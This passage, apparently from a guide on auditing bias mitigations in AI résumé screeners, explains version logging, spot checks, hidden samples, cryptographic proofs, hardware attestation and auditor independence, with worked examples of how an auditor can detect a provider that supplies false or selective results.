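- **A version record for every decision.** It should include the identifier that the screener requested, the model that answered, and the versions of the passing score, instructions and filters. Facchini also recommends a server fingerprint, a code that changes when the provider alters the setup that runs the model.
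- **A dated log of smaller changes.** It should cover new safety filters, default settings and infrastructure, even if the weights stay the same.

A small screener company may not be able to get all this from its language model provider. It can still record every identifier returned with a response, read the changelogs and run the monthly test.

### The résumé screener after an update

Suppose the provider of the hypothetical screener retrains its model on another year of applications, calls the result version 3, and keeps the same passing score. Retraining requires a full check, so the auditor runs applications from 5,000 men and 5,000 women through three models.

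| Model | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 28% | 25.2% | 0.90 |
| Version 3, as released | 29% | 24% | 0.83 |
| Version 3, retrained with every weight set to 1 | 29% | 24% | 0.83 |

The released model behaves like the copy without reweighting. The reason is in the training log. The provider had updated its training software, which then ignored the column of weights and counted every application equally. The provider's code for calculating the weights was still correct, so an auditor who read only that code would have missed the fault. A yearly audit that required a ratio of at least 0.8 would have missed it too.

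The provider corrects the software and retrains the model, which now passes 28.5% of men and 26% of women, a ratio of 0.91. After the release, the auditor runs applications from the first week's decision log through the approved version. The decisions match those in the log, and the hash stored with each logged decision is that of the approved file.

Two months later, an employer raises the passing score. This change needs only a partial check, in which the auditor recalculates the ratio from the logged scores.

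The work would be more urgent if the screener ran on another company's language model and that company gave three weeks' notice before retiring the model. The replacement would need a full check, which might take six weeks. In the meantime, the employer could have recruiters read every application that the new version rejects, so that no applicant loses an interview because of an untested model.

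## Guarding against false or selective information

Almost everything an auditor learns about the inside of a system, from test logs to the hash of a model file, comes from the provider. The provider can shape what the auditor sees through its answers to queries or the data it supplies. Honest mistakes can mislead an auditor just as badly as deliberate distortion. The same checks catch both, so the auditor can run them routinely without accusing anyone.

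### Ordinary checks

The auditor should draw the sample. For the résumé screener, the provider hands over a list of every application, showing only each one's identifier, date and job, and the auditor picks applications from it at random. Employers usually keep their own count of applicants, so the auditor can ask the employer whether the list is complete.

The auditor should also ask for the results of every fairness test, including failed ones, and check whether any are missing. If test runs are numbered consecutively and the provider supplies only runs 41 and 44, the auditor should ask about 42 and 43. Bills for computing time can reveal runs that the provider left out of its reports. The auditor can also compare dates, since a model card from March can't describe the final version of a model whose training log ends in April.

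Interviews work best one person at a time. The auditor can ask the engineer who trained the model, the person who tested it and the product manager the same few questions, such as how many versions they tried and who chose the passing score. People remember things differently, so a disagreement proves little, but the auditor can use it to decide which log to read next.

The auditor then compares the records with the system itself by rerunning logged applications and repeating a random selection of the provider's tests. A reviewer who can only recalculate totals supplied by the provider, as Guidehouse did with Meta's, would miss errors in those totals.

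### Following up one mismatch

Suppose the screener's provider has records of fairness tests for 40 employers, and the auditor picks six at random to rerun. Five match. For the sixth, the records show that 280 of 1,000 men and 252 of 1,000 women passed, a ratio of 0.90. In the rerun, 280 men pass but only 224 women, and the ratio is 0.80. The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Save copies of the log, the settings and the model file's hash before mentioning the mismatch to anyone.
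2. Repeat the rerun. The result is 224 again, so random variation in the model's answers is not the cause.
3. Confirm that the rerun used the same model, passing score and applicants as the original test. It did.
4. Compare the two lists person by person. The records show 28 women passing who fail in the rerun, and no other result differs.
5. Ask for an explanation and test it. The product manager thinks the employer had briefly lowered the passing score. But a lower score would probably have let in some men too, and the dated settings show no change.
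6. Ask someone else. The engineer who ran the test says that recruiters had overruled the screener's rejection of 28 women, and that the test program counted the recruiters' decisions. The employer's own records confirm all 28.

The mistake looks innocent, but the 0.90 is the result for the screener and the recruiters together. The auditor reports 0.80 for the screener alone and reruns the other 34 tests. The auditor also needs to check the baseline model's test, because the claimed improvement is wrong if the program counted the recruiters' decisions for only one of the two versions. If nobody could explain the mismatch, the auditor would have to treat every figure from that program as unsupported and say so in the report.

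A sample of six tests is small. It would include at least one wrong result 85% of the time if ten of the 40 results were wrong, but only 15% of the time if one were wrong.

### How many decisions to rerun

Checking a supplied figure takes far fewer runs than measuring it, as with checking which version an employer is running. Suppose the provider supplies a result for each of 10,000 women and claims that 25% pass. The auditor would need about 7,200 runs to measure the rate independently to within one percentage point. But if the claimed rate were wrong by one percentage point, at least 100 of the 10,000 results would have to be false, and rerunning 300 at random would find at least one false result 95% of the time.

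Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) analyse this kind of spot check in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*. The provider has to hand over its results before it learns which ones the auditor will rerun. To catch an error of size g, the auditor needs a number of reruns proportional to 1/g and the provider needs a number of runs proportional to 1/g², so halving g doubles the auditor's work and quadruples the provider's. They prove that no method can improve on these proportions.

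Comparing two groups' pass rates, such as women's and men's, requires checking four figures: the share of applicants who are women, the share who are women and pass, and the same two shares for men. If people judge the results, the two sides' raters may honestly disagree. If they would disagree on 3% of résumés, the method can only catch errors larger than 6 percentage points.

Spot checks don't reduce the number of real applicants the auditor has to collect. Couteau and colleagues show that artificial applicants take less effort to obtain, because the auditor and the provider can both generate the same ones from a shared random number. They suggest taking that number from a public lottery drawn after the provider has fixed the model. Any number of auditors can then check the same results.

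The conclusion applies only to the artificial applicants and may not hold for real ones, especially in small groups. Suppose the real and artificial populations differ by 1%, meaning that no type of applicant is more than one percentage point more common in one than in the other. Any overall pass rate is then off by at most one point, but the pass rate for a group that makes up 5% of the artificial applicants could be off by as much as 50 points.

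### Cases whose answers the auditor already knows

An auditor can include cases with independent labels, such as résumés with blind ratings from outside experts. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, worked out how much protection this gives. The auditor checks whether two groups have equal selection rates and whether the answers agree with the labels about as often as a good model's would. False answers tend to disagree with the labels more often, so they can fail the second check even when they pass the first.

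The labelled cases must stay private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if a provider knows what the auditor expects, it can always find answers that pass both checks, so a public dataset gives no protection.

They also prove how the chance of detection depends on τ, the amount of disagreement with the labels that the auditor will tolerate, and δ, the distance between the labels and equal selection rates. If each possible set of answers is a point in space, the sets close enough to the labels form a ball of radius τ, and the sets with equal selection rates form a flat surface at distance δ from the ball's centre.

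- If δ equals τ, the surface only touches the ball. Almost no answers look both fair and plausible, and the auditor is certain to detect a provider that has altered its answers to look fair.
- If δ is zero, the surface cuts through the middle of the ball. So many answers look both fair and plausible that the auditor has no chance of detecting such a provider.

The second case applies to the screener if the experts rate men and women suitable equally often. Their labels then add no protection against a provider that feigns equal selection rates. The proof also assumes that an honest provider's model always falls within the tolerance, so an auditor cannot use it to estimate how often a real audit would raise a false alarm.

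The researchers simulated audits of models that predicted employment from US census data and models that classified photographs of celebrities. Altered answers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers then set the tolerance at the error rate of the best model they had trained, and varied the size of the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. For models that predicted whether someone was smiling, the gap that could stay hidden shrank towards zero as the audit grew. For another attribute of the photographs and for both employment models, some of the gap could stay hidden even with 5,000 cases.

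The difficulty of the task explains the difference. Good models rarely make mistakes when predicting smiles, so the auditor can set a tight tolerance. Résumé screening is probably more like predicting employment, because experts often disagree about who is suitable.

### Hiding the sample

Some check cases have no such ambiguity. Before the audit, volunteers could apply through an employer's ordinary website and pass on the screener's decisions to the auditor. The same version should give the same answers in the audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the chance that check cases reveal altered answers:

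chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

Here n is the number of answers, m is the number of false answers, k is the number of check cases, and q is the chance that the provider can't recognise a check case. If 100 of 2,000 answers are false and q is 0.8, 50 check cases would reveal the problem 87% of the time, and 100 would reveal it 98% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues also propose a way to stop the provider from learning which cases the auditor checks. The provider and auditor first agree on a large set of candidates, and the provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then retrieves the answers for a smaller sample using private information retrieval, an encryption technique that lets someone fetch an entry from a database without its owner learning which one. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit. Fetching an entry from a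 one-gigabyte database took only about 0.12 seconds.

The table gives the calculated chances of detecting a provider that tries to hide half of its gap, with 50 check cases and a candidate set twice the size of the sample.

| Data and groups | Original gap | Smaller group's share | Provider knows the sample | Sample hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, race | 16.4 points | 34% | 68% | 90% |
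| Reoffending, gender | 14.8 points | 19% | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, gender | 2.8 points | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.8 points | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The method works badly when the gap or one of the groups is small. The roughly doubled detection rates also depend on the assumption that a provider who can't see the sample would hide nearly the whole gap to be safe. If the provider accepted a greater risk of failing the audit, the improvement would be smaller. The candidate set should be large, include enough people from each group and resemble the employer's real applicants, because the audit provides no evidence about people unlike those in the set.

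### What one fixed sample cannot rule out

An audited sample only fixes the decisions in that sample. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a system's bias could grow after an audit without contradicting any decision the auditor saw. In the worst case, the increase in the gap between the groups' pass rates is at least:

(N − B) / s

B is the number of audited cases and s is the size of the larger group. N is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if they changed. For the screener, these are the 3,600 men who failed and the 1,260 women who passed, so N is 4,860. With 1,000 audited cases, the gap could grow by (4,860 − 1,000)/5,000, or 77 percentage points. With 4,000, it could still grow by 17 points.

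These figures assume a company that can change any unaudited decision. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with ordinary models, the changes were always smaller than in this worst case. Larger audits reduced them further but did not eliminate them.

Testing fresh cases is a simple remedy. A change of 77 points would alter 3,860 of the screener's 10,000 decisions, and an auditor who reran ten randomly chosen decisions after the release would notice it 99% of the time. Detecting smaller changes takes more reruns. The formula is therefore a good reason to keep auditing a system after certifying it, rather than to give up on audits.

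### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can tie an audit to a particular model while keeping the model secret. The provider publishes a commitment, which is a code calculated from the model file and a secret random number. Nobody can use the code to test guesses about the file, as they could with an ordinary hash. The provider can't later pass off a different model as the one it committed to.

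*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine published methods for proving properties of a model and found that six were at least partly unreliable if the provider knew the test data before fixing its model. The proposed remedy is for the provider to commit to the model first. The auditor then draws fresh test data, and the provider proves how the committed model performs on them.

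They also calculate how much data this takes for a claim about accuracy. Suppose the error rate must not exceed 10%. With 10,000 test cases, the auditor accepts the model if its measured error is at most 12%. The chance of rejecting a model that meets the 10% limit, or of accepting one with a true error above 14%, is then at most one in 1,000. Halving these margins takes 40,000 cases.

The last step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The provider expresses the model's calculations as a very large set of equations, and the auditor's software runs a test on them that a false result would almost certainly fail. For the screener, the proof could show that the committed model passes 1,400 of the auditor's 5,000 men and 1,260 of the 5,000 women, without revealing anything else about the model. To support a claim about reweighting, the provider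 would have to commit to the old and new versions and prove both results on the same applicants. After release, the provider could also attach a proof to each decision to show that the committed model made it.

Producing such proofs used to be impractical for all but tiny models. Among systems from 2024, FairProof proved that a model treats similar people similarly, OATH proved fairness between groups, and ZkAudit let a provider prove audit results without revealing its model or data. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) compare FairProof and OATH with their own system.

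| System | Size of the model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| FairProof | 130 parameters | Several minutes |
| OATH | 62,000 parameters | About four days (estimated) |
| FairZK | 47 million parameters | Just under six minutes |

*Certified but Private* (2026), which presents a newer proof system, explains that the time FairProof takes grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the network. FairZK is much faster because it calculates a score from the model's weights and two kinds of population statistics, instead of running the model on individual people. The statistics measure how far apart the groups' averages are on each input and how far individuals stray from their group's average. The score puts an upper limit on the gap in selection rates.

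FairZK's result therefore applies to any population with those statistics, but the score can be much higher than the real gap. An auditor could not use two such scores to show that a mitigation raised the impact ratio from 0.85 to 0.90. The system also covers only fairly simple types of model, not a screener built on a large language model.

Proofs remain slow for large language models. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that takes 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving decisions on 10,000 résumés one after another would take about 104 days. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) still describes the extra computing as prohibitive for large models, and proposes lighter proofs.

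A proof can be valid even if it uses a poor measure of bias, badly labelled résumés or applicants unlike the employer's. A proof about the model also doesn't cover a separate rule that rejects people with career breaks, unless the provider includes that rule in the commitment. The training data need a separate proof. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a general framework for zero-knowledge audits but leaves checking the fairness of datasets to future work.

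*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues more broadly that such methods rest on unexamined assumptions, which dishonest providers can exploit, and so lead people to trust the wrong things. Tamara Paris, who also co-wrote the paper on spot checks, develops such methods herself. This objection is a reason for the auditor to choose the measure and the applicants before anyone produces a proof.

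### Attestation by hardware

Special hardware offers a cheaper guarantee. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the computer's operator can't read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how the processor can sign a report on what it has loaded, a process known as remote attestation. An audit of the screener could use it like this:

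1. The auditor and provider agree on a test program, and the provider gives the auditor the hash of the model file.
2. The processor loads the program, the model and the auditor's résumés into the protected area, and calculates a code from what it has loaded.
3. The program runs the résumés through the model and calculates the impact ratio.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the code and the ratio, with a key that the auditor can trace to the manufacturer.
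5. The auditor checks the signature and compares the code with the expected one.

This shows that a particular program and model produced the ratio. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that it can also protect both sides by hiding the model from the auditor and the tests from the provider. The encryption may slow the processor, but the model runs normally, so testing 10,000 résumés should take hours or days instead of months. According to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), researchers have already used the technique to certify figures for accuracy, fairness and safety.

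The auditor has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, as *Attestable Audits* (2025) acknowledges about its own design for running AI tests this way. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) warns that the processor's signed report identifies the model only if the processor includes the model file in its calculation, which not every installation does. Otherwise the signature might confirm only how the computer started up. An auditor can test this by asking the provider to load a slightly altered model. If the code in the report stays the same, the report does not cover the model.

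For most audits of a screener, attestation is the more practical of the two techniques. A small provider could rent suitable hardware, but it would need specialists to build a zero-knowledge proof. An auditor who can run both versions on a computer they control needs neither technique. The techniques are most useful when the provider refuses to share a model, or when thousands of customers want assurance and can't each send an auditor.

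### Who selects, pays and can silence the auditor

These checks don't help if the auditor has a reason not to use them. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a weak audit can be worse than none, because the company gets credit for compliance it hasn't achieved. One example is US privacy settlements, which often require a company to hire an outside assessor. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts ruled against the company several times during the same period. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals instead of an outside standard.

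Ideally, someone other than the provider chooses the auditor, such as a regulator, a court or a large customer. Failing that, the people affected can help choose, as they did when two advocacy groups and Upstart jointly appointed a monitor. Meta proposed the reviewer for the housing settlement, but the Justice Department had to agree.

The provider often has to pay for the audit because few others will. To limit the provider's influence over the auditor, the contract can fix the fee in advance and make it due before the auditor delivers any findings, as the researchers who audited pymetrics arranged. The auditor may still want to be hired again. Limiting consecutive audits would help, as would banning the auditor from selling the provider advice about the mitigation under review.

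Control over publication matters as much as payment. A provider can reasonably ask for time to correct factual errors, but not for a veto or an indefinite delay. The auditor should also be free to resign and say so publicly, because otherwise the provider could suppress criticism by quietly replacing the auditor.

Even an independent and critical auditor can have little effect. In 2018, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a partner at Relman Colfax, the firm that later monitored Upstart. In their final report in July 2020, they called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all, and the German Marshall Fund notes that nothing could force it to adopt them. The contract for an audit of a bias mitigation could state what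 the provider must do if its claim fails, such as withdraw the claim, tell its customers and pay for a second audit once it has fixed the problem.
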